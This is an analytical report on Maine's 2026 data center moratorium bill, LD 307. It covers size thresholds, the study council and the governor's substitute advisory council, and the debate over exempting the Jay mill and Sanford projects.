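Several other states do use megawatts, but for different purposes.

| State | Limit | What happens at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Maine (LD 307) | 20 MW | No new state or local approvals during the pause |
| Virginia | 25 MW | Minimum payments for the power and grid service a customer reserves |
| New York | 50 MW | A pause of up to a year on state environmental permits |
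| Maryland | 100 MW | Special rates and terms for connecting to the grid |

Virginia's limit is part of a tariff, a utility's schedule of prices and conditions for serving customers. Large customers there must pay for at least 60 percent of the energy they contracted for and 85 percent of the transmission and distribution service they requested, according to WFDD's *Stein's Energy Task Force considers data center protections for residents and businesses*. If a data center reserved 30 megawatts and used only 10, it would still pay for 18 megawatts of energy and 25.5 megawatts of grid service. The rule protects other customers from paying for equipment the utility built for a data center that turned out smaller than promised.

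Maryland's Next Generation Energy Act, passed in 2025, has a similar purpose. It requires special rates and terms for customers of 100 megawatts or more, so that households do not bear the financial risk of connecting them. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents residential customers, argues that 100 megawatts is too high because much smaller data centers can impose significant costs on the grid. It suggested that regulators adopt a lower threshold or ask the legislature for one.

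These figures show that regulators elsewhere also treat 20 to 25 megawatts as large, but they are weaker support for a ban at that size. A 30-megawatt data center in Virginia can still be built if its owner accepts the payment terms, whereas in Maine the same project could not have received a permit.

New York is a closer comparison. On July 14, 2026, three months after the votes in Maine, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a moratorium on new facilities "capable of drawing at least 50 megawatts", Scientific American reported. The order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, so it is narrower than LD 307's ban on state and local approvals of every kind. The word "capable" also avoids some of the trouble with "load" because it refers to the most a facility could draw rather than its average use.

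A proposal in Ohio went further than either state. In the spring of 2026, activists there were collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment to permanently ban data centers larger than 25 megawatts, Yaout reported.

### Whether 20 megawatts was too low

Critics said the limit would stop most new data centers. *Maine passes first data center moratorium* (2026), an article from the conservative advocacy group Independent Women, called 20 megawatts "a low bar for most data centers". Patrick Woodcock, president of the Maine State Chamber of Commerce, called the bill "a blanket moratorium" in a letter asking Mills to veto it, Bloomberg Government reported.

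Crossley agreed that the limit would catch most of the projects "people are worried about", especially those for cloud computing and AI. It still allowed a single company's own data center, small sites that rent space to regional businesses, and "edge" facilities, which sit close to the people who use them. But he said these "don't replace what's being paused". Wannie Park, chief executive of the software company Pado AI, was more hopeful about small sites. Park told IT Brew that the market was splitting into huge training centers and small, modular ones, and expected growth to come from the small ones over time. If Park is right, the limit would have harmed Maine less than its critics feared.

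92 Moose reported that McDonald, the Jay developer, saw the project there as different from hyperscale sites and said it would use less energy and water than the paper mill it replaced. Representative Steven Foster, a Republican from Dexter, made a similar argument about the whole state. He said Maine did not need a moratorium because it would never see data centers as big as those elsewhere, according to *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature* (Budion, 2026).

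Sachs replied that a data center should be measured against the state it is in. She called the bill a "limited, targeted pause" and objected to people presenting the Jay project as "almost a baby data center". She said its projected load could be 10 percent of Maine's load, Democracy Now! reported.

That percentage looks high for the 82 megawatts that McDonald gave. Running constantly, an 82-megawatt data center would use about 718,000 megawatt-hours a year, or roughly 6 percent of Maine's electricity sales. Reaching 10 percent would take about 130 megawatts. Sachs is still right that a project considered small in Virginia can be large enough to matter in Maine, since 6 percent is a lot for one customer.

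A moderately higher limit would not have satisfied the bill's main opponents. A 50-megawatt limit like New York's would have spared the Lewiston plan, which had already failed, and Loring's expansion to 26 megawatts, but the Jay and Sanford projects would still have been over the limit. Lawmakers would have needed a limit above 82 megawatts to spare the Jay project by size alone. That is more than four times the limit they chose, and it would have let through several projects the size of Lewiston's. Those who wanted to save the Jay project asked for an exemption instead.

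## Designing the study of energy and environmental effects

Under Section 2 of Committee Amendment A, the Department of Energy Resources, Maine's energy agency, would convene a Coordination Council during the pause to study data centers and recommend policies for them. Sachs proposed the council on February 5, a week before proposing the pause.

The council could have studied data centers of any size. Section 2 repeated the bill's definition of a data center without the 20-megawatt limit, so the council could have recommended rules for a 5-megawatt facility that the pause did not cover.

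### Four goals and eight tasks

The Maine Legislature gave the council four goals: protecting ratepayers, keeping the grid reliable, minimizing environmental impacts, and enabling "responsible and appropriately sited economic development". The last goal suggests that lawmakers expected Maine to eventually accept some data centers, under conditions the council would help write.

Two of the council's eight tasks were about electricity. It had to evaluate forecasts of data centers' power needs in Maine and across New England, and whether the region would have enough power plants and lines to meet them. It also had to find ways to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills. The amendment suggested several:

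- changing electricity rates and the way utilities divide costs among customers
- charging data centers impact fees, which are payments toward the costs a development creates
- setting efficiency standards
- making data centers responsible for securing their own energy supply
- having data centers cut their power use when demand is high or the grid is in trouble

In testimony to the Legislature, the Maine Department of Energy Resources said that states with many data centers were settling on the principles that large customers should bring their own power supply, pay for the grid upgrades they need and avoid shifting costs to existing ratepayers. The department also noted that more than 30 states had authorized tax incentives for data centers.

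One of the council's tasks was to assess water use, emissions, land use and other effects on host communities, and to find ways to reduce the harm.

The other five tasks were about information and planning. The council had to review other states' data center legislation and check how Maine's existing programs and financial tools applied to data centers. It had to consider what developers should disclose, such as peak demand and water use, and how nondisclosure agreements affected disclosure. It also had to offer towns guidance on judging proposals and on community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises benefits to the host community, and recommend which public bodies should handle developers' inquiries and how quickly. Much of this corresponded to earlier problems in Wiscasset, where a nondisclosure agreement kept residents from learning how much power a project would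 need, and in Lewiston, where the public had six days to study a project.

### A report nine months before the pause ended

The council had to hold at least five meetings and let the public comment on its draft findings. Its final report was due to the governor and the Legislature's energy committee by February 1, 2027, nine months before the pause ended.

Those nine months gave the next Legislature time to pass rules. The amendment allowed the energy committee to introduce its own bill in response to the report. If the 2027 session ended on schedule in mid-June, lawmakers would have had about four and a half months to pass a law based on the report. An ordinary law would then have taken effect about seven weeks before the pause ended.

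The schedule would have been tight if a new law had left the details to an agency. If lawmakers had told the DEP to set noise limits for data centers, for example, the department would have struggled to draft them, take public comment and adopt them in seven weeks, although an emergency law could have given it an earlier start. The February 12 draft would have allowed more time, because its pause ran until July 2028.

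The study would also have been quick. LD 307 could not have taken effect before July 29, 2026, leaving about six months for the meetings, draft, public comments and final report. The bill did not require the Legislature to act on the results, and the pause would have ended on November 1, 2027, even if lawmakers had not agreed on rules.

### Who would have served on the council

The council would have had 14 members. The amendment made the Commissioner of Energy Resources the chair and listed an "additional 13 members". Mills's veto letter and many news reports gave the total as 13, which leaves out the chair.

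Half of the seats were for public officials or their designees. These officials were the chair, the Public Advocate and the heads of the DEP, the PUC, the Department of Economic and Community Development, the Maine Office of Community Affairs and the Maine Connectivity Authority, which works on internet access. The state's two investor-owned utilities had a seat each, and its cooperative and municipal utilities shared one. The last four seats were for an environmental group, a labor organization, the Maine Municipal Association and the Wabanaki Alliance, which represents tribal interests.

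The council had no seat designated for a company that builds, runs or rents space in data centers. A business newsletter, the *Weekly Advocacy Update* (2026), raised this on February 23 and warned that without more business members the council could miss "important real-world information". It also objected to pausing development before the state thoroughly understood the effects. Supporters of the bill agreed that the state lacked that understanding but saw that as a reason to pause.

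The council would have had to judge technical claims about cooling, backup power and sudden changes in load, but no seat required experience of running a data center. Committee Amendment B partly addressed this by adding a technical seat. The chair could also have invited outside experts to help, though not as members. There was a case for keeping developers off the council, because it would recommend how much they should pay.

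### The council that Mills created instead

*New advisory group weighs potential benefits, pitfalls of data centers* (Budion, 2026) reports that Mills supported the study in LD 307. On April 29, 2026, the day the House sustained her veto, she created a similar body, the Maine Data Center Advisory Council, through *Executive Order 5*. The order gave the council the same four goals as the bill, in almost the same words, but did not pause large data centers. According to its preamble, the state should reduce risks "without precluding or delaying responsible ongoing local efforts and development activities".

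| | Coordination Council | Advisory Council |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | LD 307, which did not become law | Executive Order 5 |
| Earliest start | July 29, 2026 | April 29, 2026 |
| Members | 14 | 17 |
| Chair | Energy commissioner | Energy and environmental commissioners together |
| Data centers covered | Any size | "Large-scale", with no figure |
| Meetings | At least five | No minimum |
| Public comment on a draft | Mandatory | Optional |
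| Final report due | February 1, 2027 | January 29, 2027 |
| Pause on large data centers | Until November 1, 2027 | None |

Sources also differ on the size of this council. The Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council* called it a "15-person council", while the Maine Department of Environmental Protection's *Maine Data Center Advisory Council to Convene on June 3* (2026) put it at 17. The order lists members in 15 numbered entries, but two of those entries produced two members each. One covers both investor-owned utilities, Central Maine Power and Versant, and the other calls for at least two private-sector members.

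Mills kept most of LD 307's seats, but she replaced the Office of Community Affairs with her own policy office and added a higher education seat and the private-sector seats. Her order allowed the private-sector seats to be filled by representatives of data center developers, real estate developers or large electricity customers. According to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council's list of members, they went to the chief information officer of the Jackson Laboratory, a research institution, and a vice president of Penobscot General Contractors. The university member is the dean of the University of Maine's engineering and computing college and the university's interim vice president for research. These changes only partly answered the complaint about missing expertise, because the council had people who knew computing and construction but nobody from a data center company.

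The order also left out LD 307's eight tasks, so the co-chairs had more freedom to choose topics. It exempted the council from the state's public records and open meetings law and called for it to work openly only "to the extent practical". The council still held public meetings online and posted recordings, slides and summaries.

One part of the order went further than LD 307 by directing the Department of Energy Resources to work with the PUC on protecting ratepayers "as soon as possible", without waiting for the council's report. One concern was "stranded" assets, equipment that a utility has built but no longer has enough customers to pay for. If a utility spends $40 million on lines and a substation for a data center that closes after five years, other customers could have to pay much of the remaining cost. A contract or tariff can put that risk on the data center's owner instead.

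On May 20, the Maine Department of Energy Resources (2026) wrote to Bartlett, the PUC's chair, to ask for the commission's help. The PUC then opened an informal investigation into how much data center construction there might be in Maine and whether its rules on rates, grid connections and financial guarantees protected other customers. This work did not depend on a pause and started more than two months before LD 307 could have taken effect.

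### What the Advisory Council learned

The Maine Data Center Advisory Council scheduled eight regular meetings between June 3 and December 10, plus two listening sessions. According to slides from its August meeting, the council spent the summer on existing safeguards, risks and other states' practices, and left drafting recommendations for the fall.

#### Environment

Participants at the June 23 meeting found fewer gaps in environmental law than the debate over LD 307 might have suggested. State and federal laws already covered many effects of a large project, from site construction to noise and waste. Members suggested making the permitting process clearer and considering new requirements for noise, water consumption, cooling fluids and infrasound (sound too low for people to hear). Some also thought rules specific to data centers could be useful because the federal government had weakened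 its environmental protections. DEP staff replied that Maine's own laws were robust. For example, the state's definition of protected waters does not shrink when the federal one does. The Maine Data Center Advisory Council's summary of its July meeting describes these exchanges.

A large new data center would already have faced most of these reviews, which weakens the environmental argument for a pause. The argument is stronger for a project inside an old mill, which may stay below the thresholds for the state's broadest permit.

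Ian Hoffman of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told the council in July that closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its fluid, uses less water than evaporative cooling but more energy. The industry is moving toward closed-loop systems. A strict water limit would push developers further toward them and add to the load on the grid, so Maine could not sensibly set its water and energy rules separately.

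#### Electricity

ISO New England told the council at the same meeting that it expected large new customers, including data centers, to have little effect before 2027 or 2028. It forecast that they would later add about 110 to 130 megawatts to the region's peak demand, and would use about 800,000 megawatt-hours a year in the early 2030s and about 1 million in the 2040s.

That is a small increase for a region with a peak of around 25,000 megawatts, and it suggests that Maine was not facing an immediate rush of data centers. But one or two projects could push demand above the forecast. The 82-megawatt Jay proposal alone would account for about two-thirds of the expected increase in peak demand, and the Sanford proposal, at 100 to 300 megawatts, could exceed the entire increase.

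Members mostly agreed that a data center should pay the costs it causes, but they were less sure how to make it pay. One questioned whether an ordinary tariff would protect ratepayers from the upfront costs. Tariffs also tend to apply the same terms everywhere, although the same data center can lower other customers' bills beside an underused substation and raise them elsewhere. Bartlett said special rate contracts, which the PUC can tailor to a single customer, could be useful because proposals vary so much. He also warned against siting a data center before anyone fully understood its costs.

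Another idea was to make data centers supply their own generation. Some members wanted to require new clean energy, and one worried that new gas plants would make the region's wholesale prices more volatile. Timing was also a problem, because a new power plant can take about five years to build, while a data center may want to open in about 18 months. The data center could then draw power from the regional market for three and a half years before its own supply arrived, which could raise prices for everyone else. The rule might be more practical for larger developers, who may plan further ahead, often around 15 years.

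The council also discussed whether a project above a certain size should trigger a special rate review. Several members preferred a flexible framework to one set of rules for every project, although they thought standard terms could work for some sizes. A review threshold would affect a project's terms without blocking it, as Virginia's 25-megawatt limit does.

#### Public comments

Most speakers at the two listening sessions were worried about data centers, according to *Mainers tell advisory council they're concerned about data centers* (Budion, 2026). Karen Raye, a city councilor in Eastport, said the city had already spent scarce taxpayer money on the underwater data center proposed there. The city has no scientists, engineers or attorneys on staff, yet it must judge the project's effects on fisheries, navigation and the grid. Her account supports the part of LD 307 that would have given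 towns guidance.

Speakers disagreed about who should make the final decision. Brett Brockway, a founder of Maine Vision 2040, which promotes responsible AI infrastructure, wanted the state to protect ratepayers, the grid and the environment and "then let the towns decide". At the other session, Amy Davidoff said that a data center "isn't a one-town deal" and that neighboring communities should have some say.

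Sachs also spoke, urging the council not to exempt any data center from environmental review, "regardless of megawatt size or square footage". This was consistent with the size limit in her own bill, LD 307, which would have let smaller data centers apply for permits during the pause without excusing them from the usual reviews.

### The draft recommendations of December 2026

The Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026) had draft recommendations in writing by its October 7 meeting and spent that meeting refining them. It opened a draft to public comment in early December.

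The advisory council's draft report concludes that Maine needs thorough protections against data centers, and makes recommendations on the environment, energy and the economy (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). The recommended rules would also remove several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*).

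The recommendation on incentives covers something that LD 307's pause probably did not. Adopting it would set Maine apart from the more than 30 states that have authorized tax incentives for data centers. Public money can matter a great deal to a project, as it did in Lewiston.

In WGAN's *Maine's Data Center Debate* (2026), radio host Matt Gagnon questioned whether the state should treat data centers differently from other industries. A council member had suggested in July that the council work out whether data centers really differ from other large electricity users that matter to Maine's economy. Gagnon has a point about grid costs, because a paper mill and a data center that need the same new substation create the same expense, so a rule based on electricity use could apply to both. But Hoffman had told the council that AI training centers can produce load swings that threaten grid stability,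 which is a reason for some special rules. He added that mid-sized data centers with a mix of uses may not cause this problem.

The comment period closes at 5 p.m. on December 11, a day after the council's last scheduled meeting. Members will have to consider any comments that arrive after that meeting on their own or schedule another meeting before the final report is due on January 29. Butts (2026) reports in *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers* that the final report will go to the new Legislature and to Hannah Pingree, the governor-elect.

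### Whether the study needed the pause

The Advisory Council's work shows that Maine could study data centers without pausing them. The council had already met three times by July 29, the earliest date LD 307 could have taken effect. Its members relied on forecasts, existing laws and experience from other states, and halting permits in Maine would not have improved any of these.

The stronger argument for the pause was that developers could get approvals before the state acted on the study. This risk did not look urgent for much of 2026. A company withdrew from the Jay project (Budion, 2026, *Advisory group asking for public input on future of data centers*), and several towns, including Wells, Eliot and Wiscasset, adopted their own restrictions.

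The Jay project returned on November 9, when the owner of the former mill submitted permit applications to state regulators while the council was still working on its recommendations. The next day, Pingree said Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). Under LD 307, the state could not have accepted those applications for an 82-megawatt data center. Without the bill, the applications could lock in the DEP's current rules and spare the project some of the new ones that come out of the study.

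Planning also continued in Brewer, where city officials spent months preparing for a $1.5 billion project while telling residents they were not negotiating with developers, according to Turman (2026), in *Brewer hired a contractor to help write its data center rules*. LD 307 would have allowed such planning because it banned only applications and approvals, but it would have kept a large project from getting a permit before the Legislature had seen the council's report.

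In November, Senator Nicole Grohoski, a Democrat from Ellsworth, resubmitted the pause without the study, because the Advisory Council already existed. Her bill keeps the end date of November 1, 2027, and has an emergency preamble. Senator-elect Sophie Warren, a Democrat from Scarborough, submitted a separate bill to put the council's main recommendations into law.

Grohoski still wanted a pause with the study almost finished because of the timing. If the 2027 session ends on schedule, an ordinary law based on the January 29 report would take effect in mid-September. Developers would have seven and a half months to apply between the report's publication and the date the state could enforce any of its recommendations. LD 307 would have kept developers of large projects from using that time.

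## Deciding what to do about projects already under way

Lawmakers had to decide whether the pause should apply to developers who had already started planning. Two projects dominated that debate. One was a $550 million data center proposed for a closed paper mill in Jay, a town of fewer than 5,000 people in western Maine. The other was a data center with its own power supply on a planned industrial campus in Sanford. Both far exceeded the 20-megawatt limit, and the Jay project was much closer to construction.

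### The Jay mill

International Paper opened the Androscoggin Mill in 1965, and more than 1,000 people once worked there. An explosion crippled it in 2020, and a later owner closed it in 2023. JGT2 Redevelopment, McDonald's partnership with three other companies, bought the site that December. It demolished about 425,000 square feet of unusable buildings and worked with environmental regulators on the cleanup. McDonald told the Jay Select Board on March 23, 2026, that tariffs had stalled a plan for a wood products factory while data center developers were becoming more interested, the Sun Journal reported.

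Sentinel Data Centers, a New York company, agreed to occupy 1 million square feet on two floors of the mill, according to the Bangor Daily News, which first reported the plan on March 13. The site would be a co-location center, which houses many smaller computer systems instead of a single large one. JGT2 was to hand over the building by the end of 2026, and Sentinel planned to develop it during 2027 and open in early 2028, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*. The $550 million was for real estate alone, and McDonald said the equipment might cost even more.

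The project would need about 82 megawatts at first and possibly more later, if it passed a regional grid review. Accounts differ on where the power would come from. McDonald told the Bangor Daily News that the site had its own energy source and that 150 megawatts of solar would replace the mill's gas turbine. NHPR's *Maine Legislature passes first in the nation ban on data centers* describes a plan to use the mill's existing hydropower and grid connections.

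Solar alone could not have run the data center. Over a year, solar panels in New England typically produce 15 to 20 percent of what they would if they always ran at full output, so 150 megawatts of them would yield roughly 200,000 to 260,000 megawatt-hours. A constant load of 82 megawatts uses about 718,000 megawatt-hours a year.

McDonald said the project needed no grid upgrades and could slightly lower other customers' rates by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more electricity use. That is possible, but it fits poorly with the claim that the site had its own energy source, because the data center would pay less toward the grid if it made more of its own power.

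The case on water was stronger. McDonald said the closed-loop cooling system would need about 300,000 gallons a day to replace evaporation, less than 1 percent of the 35 to 45 million the paper mill had used.

McDonald expected 800 to 1,000 construction jobs, 125 to 150 permanent jobs and millions of dollars a year in property taxes. Mills cited at least 100 permanent jobs. The mill had employed 230 people before it closed, so the data center would have replaced about half of those jobs. In June, Sachs said legislators had asked the developers and the Mills administration for evidence to support the job and tax claims, but neither had supplied any, the Portland Press Herald reported.

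It is also unclear how many permits the project had. In March, the Bangor Daily News described the site as permitted for the project, but McDonald still lacked the permits he would need at the end of construction. Mills wrote in her veto letter that the project was under contract and had "received several permits", but she did not name them.

McDonald told the Select Board that without an exemption the moratorium would "kill this project," because the project could not wait two years. But the pause would have lasted about 15 months, and Sentinel did not plan to open until a few months after it ended. If JGT2 really had every construction permit it needed, work could have continued and the delay might have been short. The greater danger was that Sentinel or its lenders would refuse to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a building that might not get its last permits. McDonald said in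 March that Sentinel was "very concerned" about the bill.

### Sanford Woods

On February 12, Senator Matt Harrington, a Republican whose district includes Sanford, told the energy committee about the second project. He said that it was "well along in the planning process" and that the pause would harm it, but that to his knowledge the developers had not obtained any permits.

But a week later, Randy Gibbs, the lead developer, told the committee that the project was in its early stages and that it would probably take months to sign a deal with a data center company. Gibbs described a campus of more than 1,000 acres along and near the Mousam River, with a data center, industrial agriculture and cold storage, the Sun Journal reported.

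The campus would start with 300 megawatts of its own generation. Gibbs's partner, Walt Bussells, said the power would come from fuel cells, which make electricity through a chemical reaction. They would run on natural gas for at least the first few years and eventually on hydrogen. The Portland Press Herald's earlier article *New details emerge about proposed southern Maine data center* (2026) also mentioned solar power and batteries. Bussells said the campus would be "islanded", or separate from the regional grid, so it would not affect Mainers' electric bills.

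Representative Christopher Kessler, a Democrat from South Portland, countered that a large new buyer could raise the price of natural gas, and with it the cost of electricity, without connecting to the grid. Natural gas is the main driver of electricity supply costs in Maine.

The local benefits were also uncertain. City Manager Steven Buck said the campus could increase Sanford's taxable property value by 80 percent and cut the tax burden on existing homes and businesses by 60 percent, saving the owner of a $400,000 home about $3,000 a year. But if city spending stayed the same, an 80 percent larger tax base would lower the tax rate by only about 44 percent, so the 60 percent estimate must also have relied on something else.

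David Parent, the head of the local water district, said a large new customer could lower everyone's water rates for as long as it stayed in business. Gibbs later wrote in the Sun Journal that the design would use cold air for cooling and need only a fraction of the water that data centers elsewhere use. Using less water would be better for the river but would save the district's other customers less money.

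### Three choices for lawmakers

The February 12 draft would have paused large data centers that had not received permits, licenses, lease agreements or certificates before July. A cutoff date is simple to apply, but it would have encouraged developers to rush to finish their paperwork. The Jay project might have been exempt, depending on which documents counted and whether a project needed all of them.

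Lawmakers later considered three other approaches:

- Committee Amendment A had no exemptions.
- Committee Amendment B had the same pause but let the PUC free a project that met a list of conditions.
- House Amendment A, usually called H-969 after its filing number, would have added a PUC exemption process to Committee Amendment A.

The committee split over the bill and sent both of its amendments to the House. Gibbs wrote that his team thought it had the outline of a deal with committee members to let a few projects proceed under strict criteria, but that the bipartisan framework was "inexplicably withdrawn". Committee Amendment B took a similar approach.

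### How Committee Amendment B's exemption worked

A developer would have petitioned the PUC for an exemption order. The commission would then have held an adjudicatory proceeding, a formal case in which it takes evidence and issues a decision. The developer would have had to meet nine conditions. Even then, approval would not have been guaranteed, because the bill provided only that the PUC "may" issue the order. The order would have lifted only the pause, so the developer would still have needed all the usual permits.

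Five of the conditions in the Maine Legislature's text were about the developer:

1. **Control of the site.** Before the law took effect, the developer had to own the land or have a signed purchase agreement, a binding long-term lease or an option to buy or lease.
2. **Confirmed grid capacity.** Also before that date, it needed a binding connection agreement or a letter from the utility stating how much power was available at the site without upgrades that other customers would pay for.
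3. **Ability to build.** It had to convince the PUC that it could promptly sign a binding construction contract or redevelopment agreement.
4. **Ability to finance.** It had to show that it could promptly make a substantial financial commitment, such as a secured loan or an investment of its own money.
5. **Paying for upgrades.** It had to have arrangements with the utility for the project to bear the full cost of any grid upgrades it required.

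The other four were about the data center:

1. **Ratepayers.** It could not materially increase the cost of power lines and other delivery equipment for Maine customers.
2. **Size.** Its projected demand could not exceed the amount in the utility agreement or letter.
3. **Water.** Its water use and discharges could not materially harm local water resources, water systems or wastewater treatment.
4. **Natural gas.** Its gas use, including for backup generators, could not materially raise rates or infrastructure costs for other gas customers.

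The ratepayer condition covered the cost of delivering electricity but not the cost of the electricity itself. A new 82-megawatt customer can push up the wholesale price across New England even if it needs no new power lines. To protect ratepayers, the PUC could have attached conditions to an order, but the developer did not have to show that wholesale prices would stay the same.

The site and grid conditions would have excluded projects that started after the law took effect. But LD 307 could not have taken effect before July 29, more than four months after the committee released the text. A developer could have used that time to buy an option on land and ask the utility for a letter, so projects that barely existed in March could have counted as already under way.

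If a data center's demand on the grid lowered delivery rates, the PUC had to pass the savings on to customers by its next general rate case or similar proceeding.

#### The 100-megawatt ceiling

A data center with an exemption order could not increase its demand during the pause without another PUC review. The project had to keep meeting the original conditions and could not draw more than 100 megawatts through the utility's lines. The Jay project could therefore have grown from 82 megawatts to 100 on grid power, and further if its own generators supplied the extra electricity.

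The ceiling applied only to later increases. A developer with a utility letter for 150 megawatts could have sought an exemption for all 150 at the start, but one that started at 82 could not have reached 150 on grid power until the pause ended.

#### The ban on state incentives

Committee Amendment B also barred state and quasi-independent agencies, until November 1, 2027, from giving data centers of 20 megawatts or more state-funded grants, loans, certain tax credits or other discretionary benefits. Incentives that were final and legally binding before the law took effect could continue. The text made no exception for projects with exemption orders, so a developer with permission to build would still have been ineligible for new state incentives.

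The ban would probably not have stopped a town from offering a tax break with its own money, such as the one the Lewiston developer had requested. The ban would have mattered less in Jay, where McDonald said he was not seeking special tax breaks or other public funding.

### Whether Jay would have qualified

The table compares the nine conditions with what the developer and public officials had said about the Jay project by spring 2026. The results are estimates because the PUC never reviewed the project.

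| Condition | Public facts about Jay | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the site | JGT2 had owned it since December 2023 | Pass |
| Confirmed grid capacity | McDonald said no grid upgrades were needed | Needed a utility agreement or letter |
| Ability to build | Agreement with Sentinel, demolition partly done | Probably pass |
| Ability to finance | $550 million estimate, project "under contract" | Needed proof of funds |
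| Paying for upgrades | McDonald expected none | Needed an arrangement with the utility |
| Delivery costs for ratepayers | Existing connections, fixed costs spread more widely | Plausible, but needed a study |
| Size | 82 MW at first, possibly more later | Pass if the utility had confirmed 82 MW |
| Water | Less than 1 percent of the mill's former use | Probably pass |
| Natural gas | Solar to replace the gas turbine | Probably pass, depending on backup power |

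The Jay project did not clearly fail any of the conditions, but most of the evidence on money and the grid came from McDonald's own statements, which weakened its case. The grid condition was the most important because it had a deadline. If JGT2 had not obtained a utility agreement or letter before the law took effect, it could not have met the condition later.

The financing condition would also have become harder to meet when Sentinel withdrew in June, two months after the veto. Under Committee Amendment B, JGT2 would then have had to show that it could pay for the project without Sentinel or find another company, as it was trying to do that month. If the PUC had already issued an exemption order, the text left unclear whether JGT2 could have kept it for a new tenant.

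Sanford Woods had a weaker case. Gibbs said his family had owned the land for decades, so site control was probably not a problem. But the project had no data center company, and its gas use could have raised costs for other customers. To meet the grid condition, it would also have needed a connection agreement or a letter about grid capacity, even though the campus planned to stay off the grid.

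The developer at Loring might have had the best case of the three for expanding beyond 20 megawatts, because it already had a lease, a power agreement and a cooling system that used no water. It still had to finish its financing and show that its lease was long enough. It could then have received the waiver it had hoped for under Committee Amendment B.

An exemption might still have come too late for the Jay project. The text set no deadline for the PUC to decide, and McDonald planned to start site work in July. The amendment also gave the PUC $201,608 to hire consultants for the review. That money would have come from the PUC's charges on utilities, which normally recover such charges from their customers.

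### The floor amendment, H-969

On April 6, Sachs moved to add H-969 to Committee Amendment A, which had no exemptions. The Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for House Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"* (2026) describes how the PUC would apply "additional review criteria" to projects seeking exemptions. The PUC could have charged developers filing fees to recover some or all of the cost of these reviews.

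The fiscal note for H-969 refers to "projects" in general, although news reports often describe the measure as an exemption for Jay. Citizen Portal's *House narrows data-center moratorium, rejects narrow carve-out for Jay project* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the debate, reports that a project could have gone ahead if the PUC found that it was viable and had minimal impact on the grid. The confusion probably arose because Jay was the main example in the debate.

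#### Why Sachs moved it

Sachs probably offered the amendment, H-969, so that House members could approve a version of the bill that Mills was more likely to sign. On April 2, four days before the vote, Bloomberg Government's *Maine Weighs First-in-Nation Pause on Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that the governor had signaled support for the pause "with some modifications". Sachs said later that she had not talked to Mills about the bill but had worked with her administration. Mills wrote in her veto letter that she had supported the exemption and would have signed the bill with it.

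Sachs then voted against her own amendment, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 735* (2026). She may have offered it so the House could settle the question, even though she preferred a pause without exemptions. Her vote could also have been tactical, because a member on the winning side can ask the House to reconsider, though such a request would have been unlikely to succeed after so lopsided a result.

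#### Why it failed 29–115

The amendment lost because both supporters and opponents of the bill voted against it. Later that day, the House voted 82–62 to pass the bill to be engrossed without H-969. Each roll call counted 144 votes. If the same members voted both times, at least 53 of the bill's 82 supporters and at least 33 of its 62 opponents had voted against the exemption.

Foster, who thought Maine needed no moratorium at all, voted no. Speaker Ryan Fecteau voted yes.

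Supporters of the pause had an obvious reason to reject an exemption from it. Opponents had a reason too, because an exemption for Jay would not have helped projects in other towns. The Citizen Portal summary quotes a Representative Boyer as saying the measure should be "all or nothing" and opposing an exemption for a single town. Some opponents may also have realized that a bill without the changes Mills wanted was more likely to be vetoed, although this is only an inference.

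#### Whether both chambers rejected an exemption

Budion reported on April 9 that both chambers had rejected an amendment to create an exemption process. The legislative history in LegiScan's *An Act to Establish the Maine Data Center Coordination Council* (2026) lists the 29–115 House vote but no Senate vote on H-969 or any other exemption amendment.

On April 8, the Senate voted 21–14 to accept the committee report containing Committee Amendment A. Senators chose a text without exemptions when the committee had also offered one with them, which may be what the news report meant. But senators could have supported the committee report for many reasons, so the vote did not directly test support for an exemption.

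The Senate amendment with a surviving fiscal note, from Senator Margaret Rotundo, moved the council's $95,000 cost from the General Fund to the PUC, according to the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for Senate Amendment* (2026). It did not address projects already under way.

### The arguments for exempting Jay

#### Local support

The Jay Select Board and three Franklin County commissioners asked Mills to veto the bill, and the regional chamber of commerce wrote in favor of the project. Mills, a longtime resident of the county, gave their views considerable weight in her veto letter. McDonald said in March that the project had met no pushback from residents or town administrators, unlike in Lewiston and Wiscasset.

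JGT2 solicited some of that support, asking for local letters to give Mills "cover" for a veto, according to emails described in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* (O'Connor, 2026). People who write a letter because a developer asks them to may still mean what they write, but their letters are weaker evidence of what the wider community wanted.

Some local officials were also unconvinced. Selectman Gary McGrane abstained from the board's vote because he wanted more information, and later welcomed the veto because "it buys us time". Shari Ouellette, who chaired the school board, liked the idea of more tax revenue but said residents should think carefully about a data center's problems.

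More broadly, Sachs argued that Jay's consent was not enough because data centers have a "regional and statewide impact", as she told Bloomberg Government. Her argument is a good one on electricity prices, since Jay would receive most of the property tax while customers elsewhere could also pay more if power prices rose.

#### Reused buildings and equipment

The developers planned to use the mill's existing buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which Mills argued would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent. A data center on undeveloped land may need a new substation and roads, but much of the infrastructure at Jay was already in place. The project would also have brought investment to a contaminated industrial site that had proved hard to redevelop.

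The mill's old equipment reduced some risks more than others. The water comparison is persuasive because the mill had used so much more than the data center would. But a connection large enough for 82 megawatts still needs a source of electricity. According to Maine House Democrats, Sachs argued that saving the Jay project could affect all ratepayers and the grid. Neither side had a public study that settled the question.

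#### Reliance on the existing rules

JGT2 bought the mill more than two years before Sachs proposed a pause, although its agreement with Sentinel did not become public until a month after her proposal. The town had worked on the project for two years, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026). Tony Buxton, an energy lobbyist working with McDonald, said an investment this large requires certainty "that you're wanted and can go ahead". Changing the rules halfway through a project could make investors wary of Maine for reasons unrelated to data centers.

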